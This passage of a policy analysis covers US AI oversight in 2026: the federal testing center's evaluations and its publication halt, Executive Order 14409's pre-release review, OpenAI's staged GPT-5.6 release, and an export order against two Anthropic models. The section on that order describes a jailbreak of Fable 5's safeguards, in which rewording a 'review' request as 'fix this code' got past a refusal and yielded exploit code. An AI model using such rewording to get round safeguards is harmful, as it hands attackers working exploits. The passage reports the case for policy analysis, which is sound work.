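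The testing looks fair. A team that only wanted to discredit a rival would be unlikely to use Z.ai's own prompt to raise GLM-5.2's scores, or to report that the model resisted hijacking better than other open models. Selection is the more serious problem. If the government publishes the faults of Chinese models but not those of American ones, readers will get a misleading impression even if every number is correct.

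The evaluations were both safety work and trade policy. These aims conflict only when the results are inconvenient, for example if a Chinese model proved safer than an American one. The center has not published a result like that, and it now publishes so few reports that outsiders could not tell whether it had found one.

### The halt on publication

In April, the administration hired a new director for the center and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. At about the same time, according to a senior Commerce Department official cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center: Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. If the official's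 account is right, the White House's involvement began at the department's invitation.

In early May, the center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the new agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

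On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which assigned the classified test of hacking ability to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. The director of the NSA would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had restricted the center. According to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026), officials had told the center to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, citing national security.

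This reason has some merit. A public evaluation can show hackers and foreign governments which models are worth stealing or misusing, and a detailed one can reveal weaknesses before a developer has fixed them. But the center's mission covers only unclassified evaluations, and officials could have withheld any sensitive result or published a summary of it. A general halt also hides findings that would help defenders.

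Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. Budd (2026) agreed that the NSA had valuable expertise and that the government had to protect sensitive systems, but he asked them to let the center keep working alongside the other agencies and publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help outside researchers and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. His office released the letter under a headline about keeping America's "competitive edge". Even the center's defenders in Congress, then, valued it partly as a way to compete.

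The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared after the halt. The testers finished it on 8 July, and CAISI (2026) dates its release to 17 July, more than five weeks after the first reports of the White House's instruction. Officials may have exempted Chinese models or relented after Budd's letter. Secrecy about American models was also incomplete, since the assessment included hacking scores for three of them.

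The GLM-5.2 assessment seems to have been the center's last such report for some time. Members of Congress asked in August why the center had stopped publishing, and the Associated Press reported in November that it still had not resumed. In late November, the assessment was still the only item under the news heading on the center's page. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Japan's safety institute tested it and published the results on 30 October. The institute found that the new model was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at writing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

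The center's silence on GLM-5.3 counts against the view that trade policy had taken over its work, since officials who mainly wanted to warn customers away from Chinese AI would have had every reason to publish on the model. Disorganization may be a better explanation. Chris Fall became director in April and resigned in July, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). Arvind Raman was named to succeed him, according to Mullick's *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief* (2026), but by November the center again had no permanent leader and the head of NIST was its acting director.

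In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff will alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

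No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding. But outsiders would have trouble detecting a change, because they no longer see the findings. Informal reporting makes detection even harder, since there may be no written order for Congress or a court to examine.

### Who tests first

Britain's institute depended on the same kind of voluntary access, and in September 2026 it lost some of that access. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from Cairncross's office. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and also gave the reason "Because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy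 for every new frontier model.

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute and offered it only to a group of American organizations. The company said it was working with the government to widen access as quickly as possible. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not given the institute a model.

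The American position is understandable because a model that is very good at finding software flaws gives whoever has it first a chance to repair their own systems, and any government would want that chance for itself. Each additional tester also adds some risk of a leak, but this risk may be small. The US center tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models over cloud services and never holds the weights, and British testers could do the same.

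The US center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. If the British testers have to wait for this smaller team to finish, the developer may release the model before they have had much time with it, and serious flaws are more likely to be missed. The American testers also rely on British work. They ran parts of the GLM-5.2 assessment on Inspect, free testing software that the British institute wrote.

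On 11 October the *Daily Telegraph* reported that the administration had quickly reversed its request and that developers could again give Britain early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Neither the White House nor the companies immediately explained why.

For a few weeks, a request with no stated legal basis interrupted a testing arrangement that had existed since 2023. British ministers had no legal grounds to object, because the companies had never been obliged to give them access. Anthropic had particular reason to be careful after the government's June order against two of its models.

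### Two readings of the changes

On a pessimistic reading, the US institute lost much of its substance when it was given a new mission. Its founders wanted a scientific body that would help people understand whether AI was safe. By late 2026 it had no permanent director, it rarely published, and its staff answered informally to political officials. Other agencies had been given responsibility for the most important new test.

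On the optimistic reading, a flexible mission kept skilled testers in government until they were needed. After President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, a body with "safety" in its name might not have lasted much longer. Lutnick gave the institute a new name and a mission that the new administration could support. A year later, when the White House became worried about models that could hack, it already had a team with working tests and contacts at the main developers. The number of companies with testing agreements had grown from two to at least five. OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the center more money, which suggests that the center was useful, although a company might also support a body that demanded little of it.

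The optimistic reading fits the evidence well up to May 2026, but less well after that. The DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 evaluations took skill, and few governments could have assembled such a team quickly. The testers were still there after May, but much of their value had come from people outside the government being able to read their results. British ministers had founded their own institute partly because outsiders could not verify the companies' tests. If a government keeps its own results secret, it can check the companies, but outsiders still cannot.

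The new mission probably did not cause this later damage. None of the six tasks requires the center to stop publishing, and the White House could have ordered it to stop under the 2023 mission too. Britain also turned its institute towards security, but the institute kept its budget, its research on loss of control and its place in pre-release testing until Washington intervened. The American center lacked legal protection. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte to put the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the center harder to abolish, but it would protect publication only if Congress required the center to publish.

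### The four questions

Later officials reused almost everything the founders had built, including the staff, the testing methods and the voluntary agreements. No other early AI instrument was reused so completely. The agreements were useful even for the work on Chinese models. Anyone could download GLM-5.2, but the center compared it with versions of American models that had some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get.

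Officials would have had some of these powers without the center. They could still have warned the public about Chinese AI, and private security firms had tested GLM-5.2 within days of its release, but a measured comparison from NIST is more persuasive than a minister's opinion. The White House could also have pointed to the NSA when asking companies to put American testers first. Officials did need the center to withhold its results, but without it there would have been no official testing, and the public would have known even less. In all three cases *k*, the share of the harm that depends on the institute, is probably low. It would be higher if companies would otherwise have used independent testers who published their findings, or if people trust models more because they assume that a government has checked them.

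Some of the new uses served the original aim of reducing risk, while others worked against it. Measuring the hacking ability of a Chinese open-weight model serves that aim directly. Opposing other countries' AI rules works against it when those rules are good, and a general halt on publication does so more clearly. The request about British testing put American security ahead of a second opinion. This may reduce risk in the United States for a few weeks, but it leaves other countries less prepared.

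The institute's design made these changes easy. Its founders allowed its mission to be changed by announcement, gave the director no fixed term, and did not require the institute to publish its results. Companies could withdraw their cooperation at any time. This flexibility let a small team start work within months in 2023 and may have helped the institute survive the change of government in 2025. It also meant that in 2026 the White House could stop the institute's reports without having to publish the instruction.

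## Pre-release testing as a condition of release

In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a new model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI at first gave it only to customers whose names it had shared with the government. No law required this, and an executive order that President Trump had signed three weeks earlier stated that it did not create a compulsory licence for AI models. The testing agreements of 2024 had made it normal for a company to show the government a model before release, but had not given officials a say in who could use it.

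### From testing models to choosing customers

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Developers therefore got used to discussing unreleased models with officials in private.

The practice of choosing early customers came from Anthropic. In April 2026 the company announced that its Mythos Preview model could exploit flaws in major operating systems on its own. It had shared the model with about 50 organizations so that they could repair their software. When it planned to add about 70 more, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government as well. The White House raised this objection before any order mentioned a company's customer list.

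### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. According to Tom's Hardware, an earlier draft, which he had walked away from in May, gave the government 90 days with each model instead of 30. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up this process:

| Step | What the order provides | What it leaves open |
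|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Agencies build a classified test of models' hacking ability | Which abilities count, and what score is too high |
| Designation | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | How a developer could dispute the decision |
| Government access | A developer may give agencies the model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it | What happens if officials find a problem |
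| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose together who gets early access | Who qualifies, and how long the early stage lasts |
| Disclaimer | The section does not authorize a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit | What agencies may do under other laws |

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not before release to the public. The order does not limit the time between those two releases, so a developer and the government could in theory agree to restrict a model to trusted partners indefinitely. A developer that wanted to sell widely would have little reason to agree unless it feared the consequences of refusing.

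The disclaimer gives developers less protection than it seems to. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a compulsory licence by order anyway, because he cited no statute that would allow one. The disclaimer also covers only the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later without contradicting the text. The order also creates no right that companies could enforce in court.

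*Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 order did not encourage developers to hand over the models themselves. Executive Order 14409 asks developers for more but does not require them to comply. Its test also measures a dangerous ability directly, which avoids many of the problems with counting training compute, so *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, considers the benchmark a sturdier basis for reviewing models than the one in the 2023 order.

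A developer can estimate compute before it starts training, but it may not know in advance whether its model will fail a classified test. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that the criteria will not go through public notice and comment, and that foreign developers may hesitate to give their models to an American intelligence agency. The NSA's director both sets and applies the standard. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), this leaves no outside party with the expertise to catch mistakes.

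### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework, but OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 in June. Quartz (2026) reported that, in the meantime, each company was improvising its own way of keeping officials informed.

On 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

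OpenAI announced a limited preview on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company reported that the strongest version had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack on its own. Under its own standards, OpenAI rated the model below the highest danger level for hacking. The company said it had agreed to the government's request because this seemed the quickest route to a wide release, but that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It objected partly because people who defend computer systems would also have to wait for the best tools.

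Accounts of how customers got access differ slightly. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI described a looser process in which it shared names and the government gave feedback. The difference matters only if OpenAI gave access to a customer officials had objected to, and there is no public sign that it did.

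The Commerce Department's testing center, then called CAISI, ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), and he called the government's technical abilities impressive. If officials asked for those changes, they did so without a published standard.

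### A request or a licence

A White House official disputed the phrase "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" and that all testing was voluntary.

Critics thought the government was licensing models in practice. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school's AI lab, who described "a backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. They also quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who said the regime was informal and had no consistent rules. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June order against Anthropic worked as a threat to every other developer. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar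 conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), complaining that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

The official was right about the law, since OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 on 26 June without breaking any rule. But the critics were probably right about how developers saw their position. Two weeks before that date, Lutnick's department had forced a competitor to withdraw two models, and few companies would have risked the same to release thirteen days sooner.

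In some ways an informal arrangement is harder on a company than a formal licence. Under a licensing law, an applicant normally knows what to prove, how long the agency has to decide and where to appeal. OpenAI had none of this. But two weeks is fast for a government review, and an agency with a statutory procedure might have taken months. OpenAI may have preferred a quick negotiation to a slow process with better rights, at least this once.

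### When pressure becomes coercion

Jawboning means officials pressuring a private party without a legal order. They do it constantly, and much of it is harmless, as when a mayor urges shops to close before a storm or a president criticizes a company's prices. American courts have limited it mainly under the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade a company to stop distributing something, but they may not threaten it with legal trouble to suppress speech.

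In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book, but it mentioned in its notices that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers later visited distributors to ask what they had done in response. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship, even though the distributors were legally free to ignore the notices.

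The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA alleged that New York's chief financial regulator had offered to overlook insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with it. All nine justices agreed that this would be unlawful coercion if true. To decide whether an official has coerced a company, courts consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

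A month later, *Murthy v. Missouri* showed how hard such cases are for third parties. Two states and several social media users said that federal officials had pressed platforms to delete posts. The Court declined, by six votes to three, to decide whether this was coercion, because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and the plaintiffs could not show that officials had caused the removals.

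A customer who had to wait for GPT-5.6 could trace the cause more easily, because Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch and changed its plan at the government's request. Coercion would be harder to prove, because the two White House offices that made the request do not regulate AI companies and nobody has reported an explicit threat. Axios also reported that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic lost its models. The best evidence of coercion is Lutnick's involvement, because he had power over OpenAI and had just used the same power on a competitor.

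The doctrine may not apply, since courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. A request to delay a model because it can hack is also very different from punishing a viewpoint. A court would recognize the issue much more easily if officials demanded that a model give different answers about an election.

Other areas of law offer little help. Courts normally review an agency's final decision, and a company that agrees to a request leaves no decision to review. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) what legal authority officials relied on when they asked a developer, "formally or informally", to change a model, including when they raised the prospect of export controls. The senators also asked how officials recorded such requests. The letter gives no example of a threat, but records would at least let a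 court or a committee look for one later.

### The unpublished framework

On the day of the senators' letter, the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It did not say what the framework contained or who had seen it. Axios was told only that discussions with industry were under way (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had submitted edits to a draft in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026).

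Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through the framework the next day with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some smaller companies also attended, but Gold (2026) found in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of these conversations.

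Outsiders know about the framework's contents mostly from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios' *Scoop*. By their account, the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of those terms. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it. Officials from several offices would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final product.

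Excluding open models is odd in a framework about hacking, because nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. The government may have excluded them because it has little leverage over Chinese models, which include many of the best open ones, and did not want to burden only American models. The exclusion also spares open-source developers, who were mostly not consulted, from the framework's main burdens.

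If American models lead Chinese open ones by four to six months, as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggested, a 30-day delay for review would use up a sixth to a quarter of that lead. The loss would be smaller if the review overlapped with a company's own final tests, but larger if the company's engineers needed the new model for their work.

In early September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to make the government disclose the framework and the legal authority behind it. On 9 September a coalition of more than two dozen groups, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked the president to publish the framework. It was still secret on 13 October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether companies may share models with foreign governments (Conner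 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

### What secrecy changes

Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking test, developers could train a model to score just below the limit, and criminals would learn which abilities officials worried about most. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the coalition agreed that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework, but asked it to release the framework's standards, structure and operating details.

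The order classifies the test benchmark but has no provision for keeping the framework secret. A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to share the framework with everyone just because it was unclassified. That is true, but it is not a reason to keep the framework secret. Without revealing any test questions, the government could publish who makes each decision, how trusted partners qualify and how a company can object.

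Without that information, outsiders, including researchers, cannot tell whether the threshold is so low that it delays harmless models or so high that it misses dangerous ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation compares this to bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation.

A developer that disagrees with its designation is in a similar position. The order allows officials to share assessments "as appropriate", so the developer might receive its own result. But it cannot compare that result with its competitors' results, so it would struggle to show that officials had treated it unfairly.

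Favouritism would also be hard to detect, because an honest selection and a corrupt one would look much the same from outside. Even an administration that chose partners fairly would have no way to prove it. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican Party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the Democratic one, or approving a model from a company in which the president's family had invested. No public evidence shows that anything like this has happened.

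Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have seen the rules. The argument is only partly convincing, because most small developers make nothing powerful enough to be covered, and the large ones bear the delay. The advantage is more likely to come later, when a growing company has to plan for a review whose terms its competitors helped to write.

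### Tests for political content

A government that sees models before release can check for more than hacking risks. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" in the federal government. It directed agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and are ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that a neutral model should not favour. Contracts must require the vendor to pay for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke these rules. Guidance in December 2025 relied largely on vendors' documents rather than government tests of each model's answers.

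The government has a good argument that it may choose what it buys. A civil servant who uses a model to summarize public comments needs one that does not lean towards either party. The order also said the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market.

But a developer often sells nearly the same model to everyone, so a change made for federal buyers may also reach the public. There is also no agreed measure of neutrality. Testers can ask the same question from left-wing and right-wing points of view and compare the answers, but they still have to decide which differences reflect bias and which reflect the facts. An order that names only one side's dogma strongly suggests to vendors which mistakes will lose them a contract.

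China applies political tests to the market as a whole. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have needed a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator. The rules require content to uphold "core socialist values". Under technical requirements from February 2024, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of its model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer, but no more than 5% of ordinary ones. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject.

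China's pre-release tests for political content work much like a safety evaluation, with a set of questions, a way to score the answers and a pass mark. A team that can measure how often a model explains how to make a weapon can use the same method to measure how often it criticizes a government. The Chinese requirements also cover discrimination, privacy and other ordinary harms.

The James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank in Florida, warns that American pre-release vetting could move in this direction. A government that stands between a company and its revenue can extract concessions, and the first ones may well be in the public interest. The Center for American Progress similarly fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. Neither gives an example. The NSA's benchmark measures hacking, so it would be no use for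 judging political content. But officials could reuse the private meeting before a release, where a company that is losing money every day has good reason to agree to their demands.

### Passed tests as a selling point

Companies can also use a government test in their marketing. Testing a model does not certify it as safe, but customers may not notice the distinction. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* expects the American review to raise questions about how far companies trust a vendor and what they buy. A developer could advertise that the government had examined its model, even if the examination covered only hacking. Designation as a covered frontier model might also become a selling point, since it would officially confirm that the model is among the most capable.

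Just Security argues that voluntary review lets the largest developers gain legitimacy from the state while keeping out competitors. It quotes an OpenAI executive who told Politico in June that the company would push for mandatory evaluations because no lab should make such decisions alone. It also cites the law firm A&O Shearman's advice that companies approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. If early access depends on relationships, companies with a large Washington office will usually get it first.

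OpenAI has also proposed tying federal purchasing to testing. This would be easier to introduce than a licence, because the government can set conditions for its own purchases without regulating everyone else's. It would also give developers a reason to submit to tests they could otherwise refuse. An agency that handles tax records or air traffic arguably should not buy a model that no independent party has examined.

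A purchasing rule could become a barrier for smaller suppliers. OpenAI could send experts to Washington and keep them there until the GPT-5.6 tests were over. A start-up with thirty employees could not easily do the same, and might have to wait behind larger companies for the government's small testing center. Private buyers might also copy the federal rule, as Ropes & Gray suggests can happen with standards that governments write for their own suppliers. A small company would then be shut out of much of the market even though no law required testing.

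This would fit the theory of bootleggers and Baptists, in which some people support a rule for moral reasons and others support it for commercial ones. It would not show that OpenAI's safety argument was insincere. The company publicly objected to the process for GPT-5.6, which suggests that it wants predictable testing rules, not just more government involvement. Whether such a rule hurt small firms would depend on who paid for the tests and whether suppliers of low-risk tools faced the same tests as frontier developers.

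### The four questions

The officials who limited GPT-5.6 reused the testing center and its staff, and relied on the companies' habit of showing models to the government early. The idea of a small group of trusted partners probably came from Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview. None of this gave officials new legal power. The early safety instruments had little influence on China's political reviews or the order on "woke AI", though their methods are somewhat similar.

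The White House could have asked OpenAI to wait even if nobody had ever tested a model for safety, and the request carried weight mostly because of the export order against Anthropic. But officials could ask before the launch only because OpenAI had already shown them what GPT-5.6 could do. Without pre-release testing, they would probably have had to act after the launch, as they did with Fable 5. The share of the harm that depends on the earlier instrument, *k*, is therefore likely to be higher here than for the threat to use the Defense Production Act. Pre-release testing also helped OpenAI, because the government had a team that could test the model quickly and the limits ended within two weeks.

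Holding back a model for thirteen days to check its safeguards serves the original aim of reducing risk if the checks were sound, but using the same access to reward friends or change the model's answers on political questions would defeat that aim. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell which is happening, and the center has halted its public reports, one of the few sources that might have helped.

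The 2024 agreements covered access and advice but did not say what should happen after a bad test result, which left the decision to whoever was in office at the time. Executive Order 14409 has the same gap. It limits the government's first look to 30 days but sets no time limit for the trusted-partner stage, no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for objections. A company that does not feel free to refuse needs these protections as much as it would under a compulsory licence, though the order's drafters may have thought them unnecessary because participation is voluntary.

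## The export order against two Anthropic models

Two weeks before OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, US officials asked Anthropic to withdraw a model it had released three days earlier. The officials say the company refused. The Commerce Department then barred every foreign national from using the model. The department relied on export law, which predates all the early AI governance instruments. But Anthropic had spent months warning the public about the hacking abilities of such models, and its chief executive had just asked for a law letting the government block dangerous ones. Some critics concluded that the company had brought the order on itself.

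### From release to recall

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different protections. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organizations that use it to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 went on general sale with added safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its own staff, the US government, the British institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards before launch.

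The next day, Dario Amodei called for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing frontier models to airplanes, which a regulator can ground. He proposed that qualified third parties test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only for those dangers and with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". His main evidence was Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability.

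Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had meanwhile found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive took the matter to the White House. One official told Axios that officials spent hours on Friday, 12 June, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic instead described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and no details of the threat.

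Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. The company needed a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by News Times. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans.

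Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June he let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) put the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June, 18 days into the order, he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

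### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the order. A day later, David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had previously run the administration's AI policy, wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks. These explanations imply different remedies, since Anthropic could fix a jailbreak itself but would have to wait for the government to secure its own systems.

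The head of the export bureau, Under Secretary Kessler, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the model's risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, according to S&P Global.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

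Anthropic also showed the research to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had taken part in the Wassenaar talks on hacking tools. According to CEPA, the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added some new ones, and asked Fable 5 to review the code for security problems. Fable 5 refused, so they asked it to "fix this code" instead. Moussouris concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity, because defenders find and fix flaws every day. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but more than 80 security leaders also criticized the shutdown, calling it reckless, according to Krikorian in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

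The government had a better case than these results suggest. Anthropic's tests covered only what this jailbreak had produced, and a cleverer one might produce something worse. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using a model that Anthropic itself described as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If changing "review" to "fix" was enough to get past those safeguards, an official could reasonably wonder what other wording would work. Anthropic could reply that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, though it expected somebody eventually would. It also argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything new.

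Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two ways to decide whether a model needs controls. An incremental test measures what the model adds to the tools adversaries already have, while a capability test checks only whether the model has a dangerous ability, even if its rivals have it too. Judged by what Amazon's researchers obtained, Fable 5 would not have needed controls under the incremental test, and both Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 would have needed them under the capability test. The order therefore makes sense under the incremental test only if officials believed that the jailbreak could lead to abilities no rival offered, and they published no evidence that it could.

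Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, the testers Kessler cited considered the original safeguards stronger than the order implied.

### What counts as an export

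Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without a public rulemaking. Rozenshtein notes that the export bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence work by users from listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But his order covered everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident, and it did not explain what military intelligence work the models made possible, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Such access would fit the regulation better than Amazon's jailbreak does, but Anthropic says the government never raised it.

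Lutnick also relied on a section of the 2018 export statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in that section. Their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), also asked whether the dangerous ability was unique to Anthropic's models and whether the department had judged every developer by the same standard.

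The hardest legal question is whether using a model amounts to exporting it. Under American law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is a "deemed export." If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a Canadian colleague, for example, the law treats the code as exported to Canada. Anthropic would release its technology if it gave that colleague the model's weights, but a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights.

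How well export law fits the order depends on what the government wanted to control:

| Object of control | Fit with export law | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Good, since the weights are the technology itself | Mainly Anthropic's foreign employees |
| Dangerous answers | Arguable, if an answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled hacking tool | Foreign users who obtain such answers |
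| Any use of the model | Doubtful, since the user receives only answers | All foreign users, and in practice everyone |

The Harvard Law Review essay gives several reasons to doubt that answering a prompt is a release. In a 2016 rule, the export bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export regulations.

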